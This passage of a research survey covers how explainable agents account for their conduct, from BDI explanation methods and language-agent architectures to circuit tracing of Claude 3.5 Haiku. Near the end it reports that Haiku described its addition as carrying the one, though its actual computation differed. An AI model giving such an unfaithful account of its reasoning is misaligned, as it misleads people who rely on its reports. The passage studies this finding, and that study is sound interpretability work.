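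The two card actions have the same goals above them: getting a staff card, getting kitchen coffee and getting coffee. A(X) \ A(F) is therefore empty, and c is the goal of getting a staff card. The filter removes the desire for kitchen coffee and the belief that a card was available, because both would apply equally to a colleague's card. It also removes Ann's absence and the preference for the kitchen over the shop, because they concern a choice higher up the tree. The agent therefore answers that it had its own card and preferred to use it. The filter also removes the preconditions of earlier actions, on the assumption that a user who asks about X found nothing odd in what came before it.

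The filter helps less with choices near the top of the tree. If the user asks why the agent got its own card instead of going to the shop, c is the goal of getting coffee, and Winikoff's rules keep all six factors. These include Ann's absence, which is irrelevant to the choice between the kitchen and the shop. Across 1,000 randomly generated trees, however, the filter shortened explanations considerably. Once the full explanation had more than about ten factors, the median length of the contrastive one stayed roughly constant.

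The valuings are the weakest part of the answer. The method infers a preference for kitchen coffee from the agent's choosing it when it could afford the shop. An agent that chose the kitchen at random would receive the same explanation. Winikoff and colleagues propose labelling each option with its quality, cost and distance and stating how much each attribute matters. The system can then explain that the agent chose the kitchen's poorer coffee because it was cheaper and closer, even though quality mattered most to the agent. This explanation is far more informative, but it is faithful only if the agent used the same labels and priorities when it chose. The weakness matters because participants in Winikoff and colleagues' surveys tended to prefer explanations that included valuings.

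### Dialogue and disagreement

A contrastive answer also depends on knowing what the user expected. Dennis and Oren (2021), in *Explaining BDI Agent Behaviour Through Dialogue*, propose a dialogue to find this out. The two participants each have a trace of what happened or should have happened, and they question each other until they find a point where the traces differ.

Dennis and Oren use a deliberately simple language in which a program is a list of plans in order of preference. Each plan has conditions, some changes to the agent's beliefs and at most one action. A participant starts by asking why the agent did or didn't do something at a particular time. The reply to a question about an action is the plan that produced it. For a plan, the reply is the beliefs that made it applicable, and for a belief, the reply is the observation or earlier plan that created it. If the participants disagree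 about an action, some dialogue will lead them to one of three causes: a plan that only one of them knows about, a difference in how they rank two plans, or a difference in what they observed.

The dialogue always ends, because the search for causes moves back through a finite trace. Dennis and Oren give an upper limit on the dialogue's length that is proportional to gTk, where g is the number of conditions in a plan, T is the number of time steps and k is the number of plans.

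In one example, a Mars rover stops at a waypoint when the user expected it to drive on and take a sample. The user asks why it didn't move at step 17, and the rover asks why it should have. The user cites a plan with three conditions: the rover was at the waypoint, it had the goal of reaching the sampling site, and the terrain was safe. The rover accepts the first two but rejects the third, because it perceived at step 15 that the terrain was no longer safe. The user now knows which assumption was wrong and when it stopped being true.

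In another example, a robot at a site such as a nuclear waste store inspects the barrels, and the user asks why it didn't inspect the wall. Both inspections were due, but the barrels came first in the robot's list of plans, while the user thought the wall had priority. The dialogue ends when it reveals this difference. It gives no reason for putting the barrels first, so the user learns the robot's priority but not whether it was sensible. Similarly, the rover's dialogue ends with a sensor reading and can't establish whether the terrain really was unsafe.

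The "human" in both examples is a second piece of software, and the proofs assume that both participants apply the program's rules correctly. Real users forget facts and misread rules, and Dennis and Oren leave that problem to future work. Users may also have to work back through a long chain of "why?" questions to reach the decisive fact, as Davies and Esfandiari point out in *Ex-Plan* (2026).

Ex-Plan tries to go directly to the event in the trace that explains the agent's choice. In the main example, a household robot orders beer online, and the user asks why it didn't get one from the fridge. Ex-Plan first finds the plan that produced the order. It then looks for plans that would have fetched a beer and picks the one whose conditions are most similar to the first plan's. The fetching plan required beer in the fridge, so Ex-Plan searches backwards through the trace for the last event that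 made this condition false, which is the robot deleting its belief that beer was available. The user gets a particular event as well as a failed condition. If the robot could have used either plan, though, there is no failed condition, and Ex-Plan can't explain the choice unless the trace also records why the robot selected one plan over the other.

### Explanations of a particular run

Another limitation of goal-plan trees is that they describe what an agent can do but don't record when it did it. An agent that repeats an action passes through the same part of the tree several times, perhaps with different beliefs each time. In *AgentSpeaX*, Winikoff, Daoui and colleagues (2026) therefore attach a time to every factor and collect factors from the plans the agent actually ran, with the particular objects and times filled in. They also add two message types to the agents' communication language,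 so that one agent can ask another for its reasons and receive the factors in reply.

The test case is a cleaning robot that checks one location after another and picks up any garbage it finds. When a user asks why it picked up garbage at step 2, the explanation includes the belief that there was garbage at its location at step 2 and the belief that there was none at step 1, which is why it had moved on. Without the times, these two beliefs would contradict each other. The explanation also includes the goals the robot was pursuing, such as taking the garbage away, and the fact that the condition for continuing the search no longer held.

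Winikoff and colleagues call these explanations faithful to what the agent did. That is plausible, but a separate program, not the interpreter that runs the agent, produces them by applying explanation rules to a record of the run. The explanations can be wrong if the record is incomplete or if the program's rules don't match the interpreter's. Such a mismatch was less likely in Johnson's Debrief, because it reran the pilot's own decision rules. For the cleaning robot, the researchers translated the record into the explainer's format by hand. They have software that records runs automatically, but they hadn't yet written the step that converts its output. The explainer also can't fully handle plans triggered by a change in belief, and it can trace only simple inferences from one belief to another.

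AgentSpeaX works with Jason, a widely used interpreter for AgentSpeak. An ordinary Jason program provides the beliefs and goals for an explanation, but often not the valuings. Jason tries plans in the order in which they appear and takes the first one that applies. AgentSpeaX can therefore report that the earlier plans were unavailable, but it reports a preference only if someone supplies extra information about preferences. Suppose the plan for kitchen coffee comes before the plan for shop coffee and both apply. The agent goes to the kitchen because that plan comes first. The programmer may have put it first because kitchen coffee is free, but the program doesn't contain this reason.

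### From explaining conduct to justifying it

These methods provide much of what Langley and colleagues require of an explainable agent. Of the four abilities they list, BDI agents are best at communicating in familiar concepts. They can also report actions at different levels of detail, because a goal-plan tree contains both the errand and its individual steps. Langley and colleagues also want an agent to explain how events departed from its plan, which the coffee agent can partly do. If Ann leaves for a meeting before the agent reaches her office, the agent goes to the shop instead, and its explanation mentions the failed attempt to get pod coffee.

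The remaining ability is to explain the decisions an agent made while generating a plan, including what it expected from each option. BDI agents usually choose among plans that a programmer wrote in advance, and an AgentSpeak plan does not have to state its expected effects. Such an agent can explain why it selected a plan but not why the plan contains those steps. Langley and colleagues noted a similar limit in Debrief and the Army training game, neither of which explained plans that an agent had generated for itself.

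Langley and colleagues call for an episodic memory, a way to represent the agent's options and criteria, and a way to retrieve relevant memories when someone asks a question. In AgentSpeaX, the time-stamped trace serves as the memory, and the plan library and the separate explainer roughly fill the other two roles.

An agent could have all of this and still explain conduct that nobody should accept. Langley (2019), in *Explainable, Normative, and Justified Agency*, therefore asks for agents that can defend their actions by reference to social norms. His example is a driver taking a friend with a ruptured appendix to hospital. The driver speeds, runs red lights and drives on the pavement, though he takes care not to hit other cars. Afterwards he explains that he thought his friend's life was in danger, and that getting to hospital quickly mattered more than traffic laws or politeness.

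Langley calls an agent normative if it follows the norms of its society as far as possible, and justified if it also explains its activities in terms of those norms. A programmer could express norms as rules about actions or as numerical values attached to outcomes. Either way, the agent needs a way to weigh conflicting norms, and it must store the result so it can answer questions later. Langley wants explanations to give real insight into why the agent acted, rather than plausible stories made up afterward, and he argues that opaque policies learned from large training sets can't provide that insight.

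His main hypothesis is that an agent that can explain itself and follow norms can also justify itself without extra mechanisms, because it can treat norms much as it treats goals. He acknowledges that this doesn't follow from the definitions, since norms might need richer explanations than goals do, or questions about them might need different kinds of answer. He suggests adding each ability to an existing architecture separately, then combining the two and checking whether the agent gives acceptable explanations, but he doesn't report having done so.

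In a BDI agent, the driver's defence would probably appear as a valuing that ranks saving a life above stopping at a red light. This would show which norm had prevailed, but the ranking would come from a programmer. A delivery robot programmed to rank punctuality above stopping at red lights could give an explanation of the same form. A person reading that explanation could spot the bad ranking and change it, which is an advantage over an agent that explains nothing. But the person would have to judge that the ranking was bad.

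## The case for explicit architectures built from learned parts

People wrote most of the knowledge in the agents described so far by hand, so those agents could handle few situations that their designers had not foreseen. Trained networks handle photographs, ordinary language and unfamiliar requests much better. The third camp therefore keeps the layout of a cognitive architecture but uses trained networks for some or all of its parts.

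An observer of such a system reads the messages that pass between the parts instead of trying to read the inside of a learned part. How much this reveals depends on which jobs the networks do and on the form of their messages. An observer can learn a good deal from "The fridge is empty" but almost nothing from a list of a thousand unlabelled numbers.

### Language models inside a designed loop

In *Cognitive Architectures for Language Agents*, Sumers, Yao and colleagues (2023) set out CoALA, a general plan for agents built around a language model. They compare language models to early production systems, which rewrote strings of symbols using rules such as XYZ → XWZ, which replaces Y with W. Given a prompt X, a language model adds a continuation Yᵢ with probability P(Yᵢ | X), so it resembles an enormous set of production rules of the form X → XYᵢ, each with a probability attached. But unlike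 Soar's rules, which a person can read one by one, the model's "rules" exist only as the combined effect of billions of parameters.

Production systems became agents when architectures such as Soar gave them memories and a procedure for making decisions. Sumers and colleagues propose adding the same components to language models, which retain nothing from one call to the next. In their framework, CoALA, the surrounding program holds the working memory as a set of variables, including current goals and recent observations. Before each call, the program builds a prompt from some of these variables. After the call, it converts the model's text back into variables, such as the name of an action and its arguments. Like Soar, CoALA also has long-term memories for events, facts and skills. The memory for skills, called procedural memory, consists of the model's weights and the program's code.

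CoALA divides actions into external and internal ones. External actions, such as moving a robot or using a website, affect the outside world. The three kinds of internal action are retrieval, which copies something from long-term into working memory; reasoning, which calls the model and writes the result into working memory; and learning, which writes to long-term memory. In each decision cycle, the agent uses retrieval and reasoning to propose actions, evaluate them and select one, then executes it and observes the result.

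A developer can log every prompt, reply, memory entry and action in this loop, but the computation that turns a prompt into a reply stays hidden. Sumers and colleagues describe agent code as interpretable but brittle, and model weights as flexible but hard to interpret. They recommend using code sparingly, which leaves much of the decision to the model's hidden computation.

How much the log explains also depends on the decision cycle. ReAct, an early language agent, writes a passage of reasoning and then generates one action without evaluating alternatives, so its log contains no rejected options to compare with the chosen action. SayCan, a kitchen robot, scores each of 551 fixed skills by combining a language model's output with a learned estimate of the skill's value. An engineer can see which skills came second and third, but the only reasons recorded are numbers. Tree of Thoughts comes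 closest to the deliberation in Soar, because it proposes several lines of reasoning, evaluates each and can backtrack. According to Sumers and colleagues, most language agents in 2023 still proposed a single action.

Learning can also produce readable results. Voyager, an agent that plays Minecraft, writes new skills as short programs, such as one for crafting a stone sword, and stores those that work. An engineer can read these programs, whereas further training would change the model's behaviour by altering its weights. But Sumers and colleagues warn that letting an agent write to its procedural memory is much riskier than letting it store facts or events, because the new code may contain bugs or subvert the designers' intentions.

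### Models that propose and programs that check

In many language agents, the model evaluates its own proposals. Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues argue in *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* (2024) that other programs should do this instead. They tested models on planning puzzles with formal rules, where software can check every step. Claude 3 Opus solved 356 of 600 block-stacking problems without a worked example. It solved none when the researchers gave the actions and objects misleading names, although the logic was the same and the change would not have affected a standard planning program. Kambhampati and colleagues infer that the models were recalling familiar plans more than working out new ones. GPT-4 was also poor at checking answers. It did worse on a graph-colouring task when it criticised its own solutions, because it failed to recognise correct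 ones and moved on to wrong ones.

They propose a loop called LLM-Modulo:

1. The language model reads the problem and suggests a plan.
2. A set of critics examines the plan, each for a different kind of fault. One might test whether every action is possible at the moment when the agent would perform it.
3. If a critic finds a fault, the program sends the criticism to the model, which suggests another plan.
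4. The loop stops when the critics accept a plan or the program runs out of attempts.

If the critics are sound, any plan they accept is also sound. Completeness, the guarantee of finding a plan if one exists, depends on whether the model can generate all the relevant candidates. The model can also help people write the formal task description that the critics use. Experts correct this description before planning starts, much as they once corrected the rules that knowledge engineers drew up from interviews.

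The claim that models can't plan has held up less well than the loop. *LLMs Can Plan Only If We Tell Them* (2025) reports that a better prompting method can beat earlier results, including those of systems with external checkers. *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (2026) gives a more mixed picture. The best configuration solved 78% of solvable tasks when it wrote the whole plan in advance, but at most 40% when it acted step by step, and the systems recognised fewer than 10% of impossible tasks as impossible. The four models tested included Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, a small model far behind the strongest systems of 2026, so the scores probably understate what current models can do.

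A separate checker would make an agent more transparent even if the model rarely made mistakes. It gives a reason that a person can test, such as "the door is locked, so the robot can't enter", without relying on the model's account of itself. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues also show how to get more information from a log without examining the model's internals. In their experiment, agents had separate commands for inspecting the world and for changing it, so anyone reading the log could see whether an agent had looked before it acted, and agents mostly hadn't.

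Some designs take planning away from the model. In one *SokoBench* (2026) set-up, a language model translates a box-pushing puzzle into a formal planning language, a parser checks that the translation is well formed, and a conventional planner searches for the shortest solution. The planner's choice of moves can be inspected, but the translation still comes from the model. If the model puts a box one square too far left, the parser may find nothing wrong, and the planner will solve the wrong puzzle. *A Systematic Study of Large Language Models for Task and Motion Planning* (2025) guards against this in a robot experiment by counting a plan based on the model's formal problem as a success only if it's also valid in the researchers' own correct version. That check wouldn't be possible for a robot in someone's kitchen, which would have no correct version to compare with.

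### One journey through the loop

Suppose the travel assistant from the start of this report now uses an LLM-Modulo loop, and the user mentions a heavy suitcase. The following record is a hand-made illustration with the same three journeys.

```
 1  user       get me to Leeds by noon tomorrow; I'll have a heavy suitcase
 2  model      goal: arrive in Leeds before 12:00
 3  model      requirement: no changes, because of the suitcase
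 4  model      proposal 1: coach, arrives 12:20
 5  checker    reject: arrives after 12:00
 6  model      proposal 2: train via Doncaster, arrives 11:25, £38
 7  checker    deadline met
 8  checker    reject: one change, maximum is zero
 9  model      proposal 3: direct train, arrives 11:15, £70
10  checker    accept: deadline met, no changes
11  program    book proposal 3
```

If the user asks why the assistant didn't book the £38 train, lines 3 and 8 contain the answer. She can reply that her suitcase has wheels, and the program can delete line 3 and start again. The assistant also connected suitcases with changes of train, which the symbolic version could have done only if a programmer had thought about luggage beforehand. But no rule makes that connection, and the record doesn't show an engineer why the model made it or why it turned a likely preference into a strict requirement.

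It also doesn't explain why the model suggested the coach first. That did no harm, because a checker rejected the coach. Journeys that the model never suggests are a bigger problem. Suppose the timetable had also listed a slower direct train that cost £45 and arrived at 11:50. It would have passed both checks, but the loop would still have stopped at line 10, and the user would have paid £25 more than necessary. When Soar failed to propose pouring from an empty jug, an engineer could find the rule responsible, but here there is no proposal rule to find. The engineer could add a checker for price, but would first have to notice that one was missing.

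### Keeping information inside the boundaries

For the record above to be complete, the parts must also communicate only through it. If the model receives the whole conversation each time it makes a proposal, it might choose the direct train because of some other remark, and lines 2 and 3 would then omit part of the reason. The program can prevent this by controlling what each part receives.

Chi, Davies and colleagues (2026), in *COGENT*, do so in a system that simulates how people use desktop software. Language models carry out most of its steps, but they exchange records with fixed fields. One step notes which parts of the screen the simulated user notices, others recall knowledge and interpret the situation, and later ones form an intention and choose an action. The action can be chosen only from controls the simulated user noticed or procedures it remembered. After perception, only the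 last step receives the original screenshot, which it uses to find the control the system has already chosen.

These boundaries let researchers change one entry and follow its effects. With an empty memory, the simulated user needed six inputs to find and open the file manager. After the researchers added knowledge of the icons, it opened the program with its first click. When they raised its initial frustration, it asked for help after one failed attempt instead of trying again. The researchers ran each condition only once, so the six published examples show how an edit can affect the rest of the system, but not how reliably it does. Chi and colleagues also note that even when the memory is empty, what the language model learned in training still contributes to how it interprets the screen.

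Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Explore-Execute Chain*, separate planning from action inside a single model. The model first writes a short plan of at most 512 tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and then works through the solution. If c is the question, π the plan and e the detailed working, they write the process as

p(π, e | c) = p(π | c) × p(e | π, c)

Both stages are readable text. But the second term includes c as well as π, so the model can go back to the question while it works instead of relying only on the plan. When Yang and colleagues prepared training data by producing a solution first and then summarising it as a plan, the model learned to ignore the plan. They therefore had the model write a new solution from each plan, and later rewarded it for keeping the two aligned. This training encourages a model to follow its plan, whereas COGENT's program withholds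 the information that would let a later step bypass the record. Experiments are needed to determine whether a written plan governs what a language agent does.

### Soar and ACT-R with a language model attached

Builders of older architectures often put the symbolic system in charge and treat the language model as a source of knowledge. *Probing a Vision-Language-Action Model for Symbolic States* (2025) summarises three ways of doing this from work by James Kirk, Robert Wray and John Laird. The agent can query the model directly and extract what it needs from the reply. A program can store the model's replies for the agent to consult later. Or the model can write a program that runs as part of the agent's work on the task.

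The three methods leave different records. Suppose a household robot run by Soar has no information about where clean mugs belong. If it queries the model directly, the trace can include the question, the reply "in the cupboard" and the operator Soar selected as a result. If the answer comes from a store, the trace may look the same as if a person had entered the fact, so the programmer must also save its source. If the model writes a program for tidying mugs, an engineer can read every line before the robot runs it. The engineer can't see why the model associates mugs with cupboards in any of these cases, but the model's influence enters at a known point, and Soar still selects the operator.

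CogRec consults its language model during a task. *NL2GenSym* (2025) uses a language model earlier, to turn natural language into Soar rules. Wray, Kirk and Laird have also used language models to turn a problem description into a specification for a symbolic system. These earlier uses are attractive for transparency because a person can correct the model's output before the agent acts on it. They help less when a robot meets something unexpected and needs an answer at once.

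*Using Natural Language for Human-Robot Collaboration in the Real World* (2025) puts a Soar agent at the centre of a robot system. The agent is meant to combine the robot's physical abilities, a language model's knowledge and its own knowledge of the situation. The project had done little to connect the language model to the Soar agent, so there is little evidence yet that the full design works.

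Oltramari makes a similar proposal for ACT-R in *A Path Towards High-Level Reasoning Through Cognitive Neuro-Symbolic Systems*. He would connect a trained network to ACT-R's perception and an external knowledge base to its memory for facts. He puts the cognitive architecture at the centre, rather than a language model, because people can inspect its inner workings and because its designers built it to reproduce stable mechanisms of human thought. In his example, ACT-R helps a mechanic with a car that has power but won't start. One rule is to check the spark plugs if the engine holds compression and the fuel system works. The mechanic could read that rule and the two facts it depends on. If a network had determined from a sound recording that the engine holds compression, the record would contain that result without the reasons for it.

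Oltramari also wants to feed facts from the knowledge base into the network to help it interpret what it perceives. This would make that part of the system harder to understand, because researchers usually convert such facts into vectors (lists of numbers) before giving them to a network. An engineer could still look up a fact in the knowledge base, but would have difficulty telling whether it had changed what the network perceived.

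### Learned parts in BDI agents

A trained network can be used in several parts of a BDI agent. In *Integrating Machine Learning into Belief-Desire-Intention Agents*, Andrea Agiollo and Andrea Omicini sort existing systems by whether learning serves the agent's beliefs, desires, intentions or actions. They use the term eliminativism for developers' tendency to drop such concepts once a language model seems to work without them, and they consider it harmful to the engineering of larger systems. In their view, many language agents already have something like a set of beliefs, in the form of text about the world, even when their developers don't use the word.

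The choice of place matters a great deal for explanation, as the following table shows for an agent in which everything else is symbolic.

| What the network does | What an observer can read | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Turns sensor data into beliefs | The new belief and each decision that uses it | Why the network interpreted the data that way |
| Suggests goals | The goals the agent adopted | Why it suggested these goals and no others |
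| Chooses among plans | The available plans and the chosen one | Why that plan won |
| Carries out an action | The command it received | How it turned the command into movement |

Using a network to choose among plans weakens contrastive explanations more than other kinds. The coffee agent could still report that the office was unavailable because Ann was out, but not why it preferred the kitchen to the shop. If a network instead recognises Ann's face, the agent can still give all its reasons, although one may be false if the network misidentifies her.

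*An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* (Luckcuck, Taylor and Farrell, 2022) applies this logic to robots in places such as nuclear waste stores. A BDI agent makes the high-level decisions, such as where to go next, and neural networks handle narrower tasks such as classifying images. All the robot's information passes through a "Central Executive", which contains the agent and a separate explainer. Two components may communicate directly to save time, but only if they send the executive the same information.

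In their example, a rover inspecting steel drums abandons its route to waypoint B and goes to waypoint C. When the operator asks why, the explainer reports that the sensors indicated an obstacle on the way to B and that the rover must not collide with obstacles. Because the explainer stores the raw sensor data along with the resulting belief, it can also show the operator a picture of the supposed obstacle. The operator can then see that it was a shadow, although not why the network classified it as an obstacle.

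The design also covers questions about actions the rover hasn't taken. If an inspector asks why it can't go to a waypoint beside a drum, the explainer tells the agent to evaluate the instruction without carrying it out, then reports that the waypoint is closer to the drum than the rules allow. Debrief, the explainer for simulated pilots, also reran decisions, but only after the mission. Luckcuck and colleagues note that existing agents would probably need changes to support such a dry run. They present a template and worked examples but no working robot.

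A robot needs several levels of description as well as a boundary between decisions and perception. Sridharan's *Toward An Architecture for Robots in the Era of Foundation Models* describes an architecture with two levels. At the coarse level, the robot uses logic to plan with objects, places and abstract actions, such as carrying a book to the office. At the fine level, it converts each abstract action into smaller steps and uses probabilities to handle uncertainty in sensing and movement. It uses formal links between the levels to select the details relevant to the current action. The robot can therefore describe its behaviour, in terms of goals and beliefs, as an errand or as a sequence of movements.

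Some of Sridharan's learned parts are transparent. His robots learn to predict the behaviour of teammates with "fast and frugal" trees, which are short series of questions that can produce an answer at any step. A tree might first check whether the teammate is carrying a box and, if so, predict that it will walk to the door. A person can follow such a tree from the first question to the prediction. Sridharan reports that systems with these trees outperformed leading methods after training on about 5,000 examples, while the other methods needed several hundred thousand. He also allows for adding learned vectors that describe what the robot perceives, but notes that they may represent states and actions that people have no labels for.

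### Planning with a learned world model

Unlabelled vectors are central to a design that Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, published in 2022. Its modules are laid out explicitly, but most of them are trained networks. A perception module turns observations into a description of the current state. A world model predicts how that state will change after an action. A cost module scores the predicted states, and an actor proposes actions. A configurator adjusts the other modules to the current task. Oltramari treats the design as a sign that a leading figure in deep learning had come to accept cognitive architectures. The cost module provides motivation, and Oltramari compares its role to the amygdala's in producing basic states like pain and pleasure.

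For such a system, planning means finding the actions with the lowest predicted cost. If s₀ is the current state and F is the world model, each predicted state is

sₜ₊₁ = F(sₜ, aₜ)

and the actor looks for the actions a₀, a₁, …, aₙ₋₁ that minimise

C(s₁) + C(s₂) + … + C(sₙ)

where C is the cost. A robot would normally carry out the first action, observe the result and plan again, because its predictions become less reliable the further ahead they reach.

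Suppose a robot arm could reach for a cup from the left, at a predicted total cost of 2.1, or from the right, at 3.4. An engineer can read both options and their costs, and can truthfully say that the arm went left because the predicted cost was lower. Soar's trace explained more, because the numbers four and six stood for moves that anyone could count. The arm's 3.4 depends on vectors that may represent a likely collision with a vase, an awkward grip or something that people have no word for.

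Meta's V-JEPA 2 (2025) implements part of this approach. Researchers trained a network on more than a million hours of internet video, then used less than 62 hours of robot video to teach it to predict the effects of a robot arm's movements. Arms in two laboratories could then pick up and place objects without any training data from those laboratories. A person set each goal by supplying an image of the desired result. The robot converted the image into a vector and searched for movements whose predicted result was close to it. A person can see the goal and the movements, but the predictions that connect them are vectors, which people can't read directly.

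Separate parts still help an observer in this situation. An engineer can compare each prediction with what the robot perceives afterwards. If the arm knocks over a vase and the prediction was wrong, the engineer should check the world model first. If the prediction was accurate but the cost was still low, the engineer should check the cost module. Designers can also build the cost from named terms, such as distance to the goal and risk of collision, which would show whether the arm avoided the right side because of the vase. An end-to-end network that turns images directly into movements gives the engineer no prediction or cost to examine.

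People can also try to label the vectors after training. *Probing a Vision-Language-Action Model for Symbolic States* does this with a network that turns images and instructions into robot movements. The researchers look in the network's hidden layers for symbolic states, such as the relations between objects, that a cognitive architecture can use. A successful label would let the architecture record "the cup is on the plate" beside the numbers. But a separate program would produce the label, and the network might base its movement on other information in the same vector.

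### A map that points towards the goal

Graz University of Technology (2026) announced a planner that uses vectors in a way that is somewhat easier to follow. Hui Lin, Wolfgang Maass and colleagues describe it in *Nature Machine Intelligence*. The planner combines three ideas from brain research: it learns a cognitive map, which turns relations between things into positions in a space; it generates possible next steps partly at random; and it builds plans from reusable components.

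Maass's group had already presented a simple network that learns a cognitive map of its surroundings and uses it to plan, in *Local prediction-learning enables neural networks to plan* (Stöckl and Maass, 2022). In the new system, the map guides the search for a solution. The program samples a possible step and pursues it if it leads towards the goal. It then evaluates its options again from the new position, so it doesn't have to calculate every route to the end.

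A simplified example in two dimensions shows how a map can give this sense of direction. Let s be the current position, g the goal and a the change in position that an action would cause. A program can score the action as

score(a) = a · (g − s)

If s is (1, 1) and g is (5, 4), then g − s is (4, 3). A step of (1, 0) scores 4, a step of (0, 1) scores 3 and a step of (−1, 0) scores −4. The first step points most directly towards the goal. If a wall blocks it, the program can take the second without new training. A person could draw this map on paper and see why the program chose one step over another.

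The researchers tested their planner on finding a route through a two-dimensional space, which is similar to this example, and in an abstract space with more dimensions. They also tested it on a puzzle in which it had to assemble a silhouette from building blocks and take it apart. In the puzzle, an observer could see which block the program placed next and might be able to measure how much closer that step brought it to the goal. But the directions in the map need not correspond to anything as simple as "the roof is finished". Reusable components could make a plan easier to read if each one matched a recognisable block or action.

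In its announcement, the university says the planner passed all three tests and can adapt to new situations without retraining, but gives no success rates and makes no claims about explanation. Maass says the work is at a relatively early stage. He and his colleagues don't intend the planner to compete with large language models, but see possible uses for it in robots and vehicles that have to run on little energy.

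## The case for end-to-end networks examined from the inside

A designed architecture can make a learned network's inputs and outputs readable, but the network's internal workings stay hidden. Researchers in the fourth camp want to train the most capable system they can, without deciding in advance how it should think, and then study those workings. Their case rests partly on Rich Sutton's argument that general methods with more computing power eventually beat designs based on human ideas about thinking. They also have a transparency argument. An architecture has room only for the kinds of reasoning its designers thought of, but a trained network may reason in ways no designer would have planned, which people can discover only by studying the network.

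*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) compares the study of neural networks to biology. Training, like evolution, is a simple process that produces intricate results, and biologists had to work out how organisms function without having a blueprint to consult. Lindsey and colleagues therefore want a tool like a microscope that would show a network's mechanisms with as few prior assumptions as possible.

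Earlier methods mostly scored a network's inputs. LIME (2016) makes many slightly altered copies of an input, records the network's answers and fits a simple model to them. SHAP (2017) uses a formula from game theory to divide credit for the answer among the inputs. Saliency maps highlight the pixels to which the answer is most sensitive. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019), Cynthia Rudin objected that explanations added afterwards can misdescribe the model. She argued that an explanation that matched the model completely would be equivalent to it, so nobody would need the original. She added that a saliency map shows which parts of an image a network uses but not how it uses them. For one photograph of a dog, a network's maps for "husky" and "flute" looked almost alike. Rudin wanted people to use models they could understand from the start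 when the stakes were high.

### How circuit tracing works

Circuit tracing is a method for studying the steps between a model's input and output. Lindsey and colleagues applied it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small language model that the AI company Anthropic released in October 2024. Like other models of its kind, Haiku turns each token into a vector and passes it through a series of layers. Attention moves information from one token to another, and artificial neurons process the information at each token. Single neurons are poor units of study because each one is usually involved in many unrelated computations.

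The first step is therefore to replace the neurons with something easier to read. As Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, explain, researchers train a second network to reproduce the neurons' outputs from a much larger set of units, called features. If y is the neurons' output and ŷ is the reconstruction, the training minimises

Σ‖ŷ − y‖² + λ × (penalty for active features)

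where the sum runs over the layers and λ sets how heavily the penalty counts. The penalty keeps most features switched off at any moment. Haiku's replacement had 30 million features, of which about 235 were active per token on average. To label a feature, researchers read the passages of text that activate it most strongly. One feature might respond to mentions of Texas, another to words that rhyme with "it".

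The second step is to draw a graph for one particular prompt. The features don't reproduce the neurons perfectly, so the researchers add "error nodes" that make up the difference. They also copy the original model's attention pattern and hold it fixed. With these adjustments, the copy gives exactly the same output as Haiku on that prompt, although nobody can interpret the error nodes. The influence of feature s on a later feature t is

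A(s→t) = a(s) × w(s→t)

where a(s) is how active s is and w(s→t) is the strength of the connection. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a "Texas" feature has an activation of 3 and a connection of 0.4 to a "say Austin" feature, while a "say a capital" feature has an activation of 2 and a connection of 0.5. They contribute 1.2 and 1.0, so "say Austin" receives 2.2 in all. Without the Texas feature it would receive 1.0.

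Even a short prompt can produce millions of connections. A pruning program keeps only the parts that most influence the output. Pruning typically removes nine-tenths of the nodes and reduces the explained share of the behaviour by 20%. Researchers then group related features by hand.

So far the graph describes only the copy, which might reach the same answer through a different mechanism. In the third step, researchers suppress or activate the graph's features in the original model and check whether the output changes as the graph predicts. This is the best reply to Rudin's objection, because a wrong account of the mechanism should lead to wrong predictions about the effects of interfering with it.

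### From Dallas to Austin

Lindsey and colleagues gave Haiku the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", and it correctly completed the sentence with "Austin". It might have worked out that Dallas is in Texas and then recalled the capital of Texas, or it might have memorised a link between the two cities. The graph contained a path from "Dallas" to "Texas", and another from "Texas" and "capital" to "say Austin".

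The researchers tested these paths by suppressing groups of features. When they suppressed "Dallas", the Texas features weakened and Haiku named other state capitals. Suppressing "capital" left the Texas features largely unchanged. When they replaced the Texas features with California features from a similar prompt about Oakland, Haiku answered "Sacramento". The prompt had not changed, so this is strong evidence that Haiku used the state as an intermediate step.

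The graph also contained a direct connection from "Dallas" to "Austin", so Haiku was using the shortcut at the same time. The researchers found parallel routes like this in almost every prompt they studied. An accurate explanation of Haiku's answer would therefore have to include both routes and how much each one contributed.

### A rhyme chosen in advance

A language model writes one token at a time, so Lindsey and colleagues expected Haiku to improvise a rhyme when it reached the end of a line. They gave it the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" and asked for a couplet. Haiku's second line compared the man's hunger to "a starving rabbit".

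The graph showed that features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before Haiku had written any of the second line. The "rabbit" features also helped produce the word "like" in the middle of the line, which set up the comparison. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features at the line break, Haiku wrote a different line that ended in "habit". The same kind of intervention had no effect at other positions. In a random sample of 25 poems, the researchers inserted features for a new word, such as "green", and Haiku ended its line with that word in 70% of cases.

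Haiku has no planning module, and it was trained only by predicting the next token and being rewarded for finished answers. Yet here it represented possible endings in advance and wrote towards one of them. This meets much of the definition of a plan used for cognitive architectures, because the goal shapes the earlier steps. It is less clear that Haiku deliberated. The graph shows two candidates and an outcome, but nothing like Soar's preferences that would explain why Haiku chose "rabbit" over "habit". The researchers found features for planned words in only about half the poems they examined, so either Haiku doesn't always plan or the method misses some of its plans.

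### Arithmetic that nobody taught

Haiku's method of addition is the clearest example of reasoning that a designer would not have planned. A programmer building an adding module would probably have it add the units, carry the one and add the tens. To add 36 and 59, Haiku instead runs two calculations in parallel. One estimates that the sum is near 92, and the other uses a feature for "a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9" to find that the answer ends in 5. Together they give 95. When Haiku was asked how it got the answer, its explanation was that it carried the one, so anyone relying on that explanation would have misunderstood how it added the numbers.

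The same 6-plus-9 feature was active in places where the researchers hadn't thought to look for addition. In one list of academic references, Haiku had to predict the publication year of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The feature helped it reach 1995 by adding the volume number to the year before the journal was founded. When the researchers replaced the feature with one for 9 plus 9, the prediction changed to 1998.

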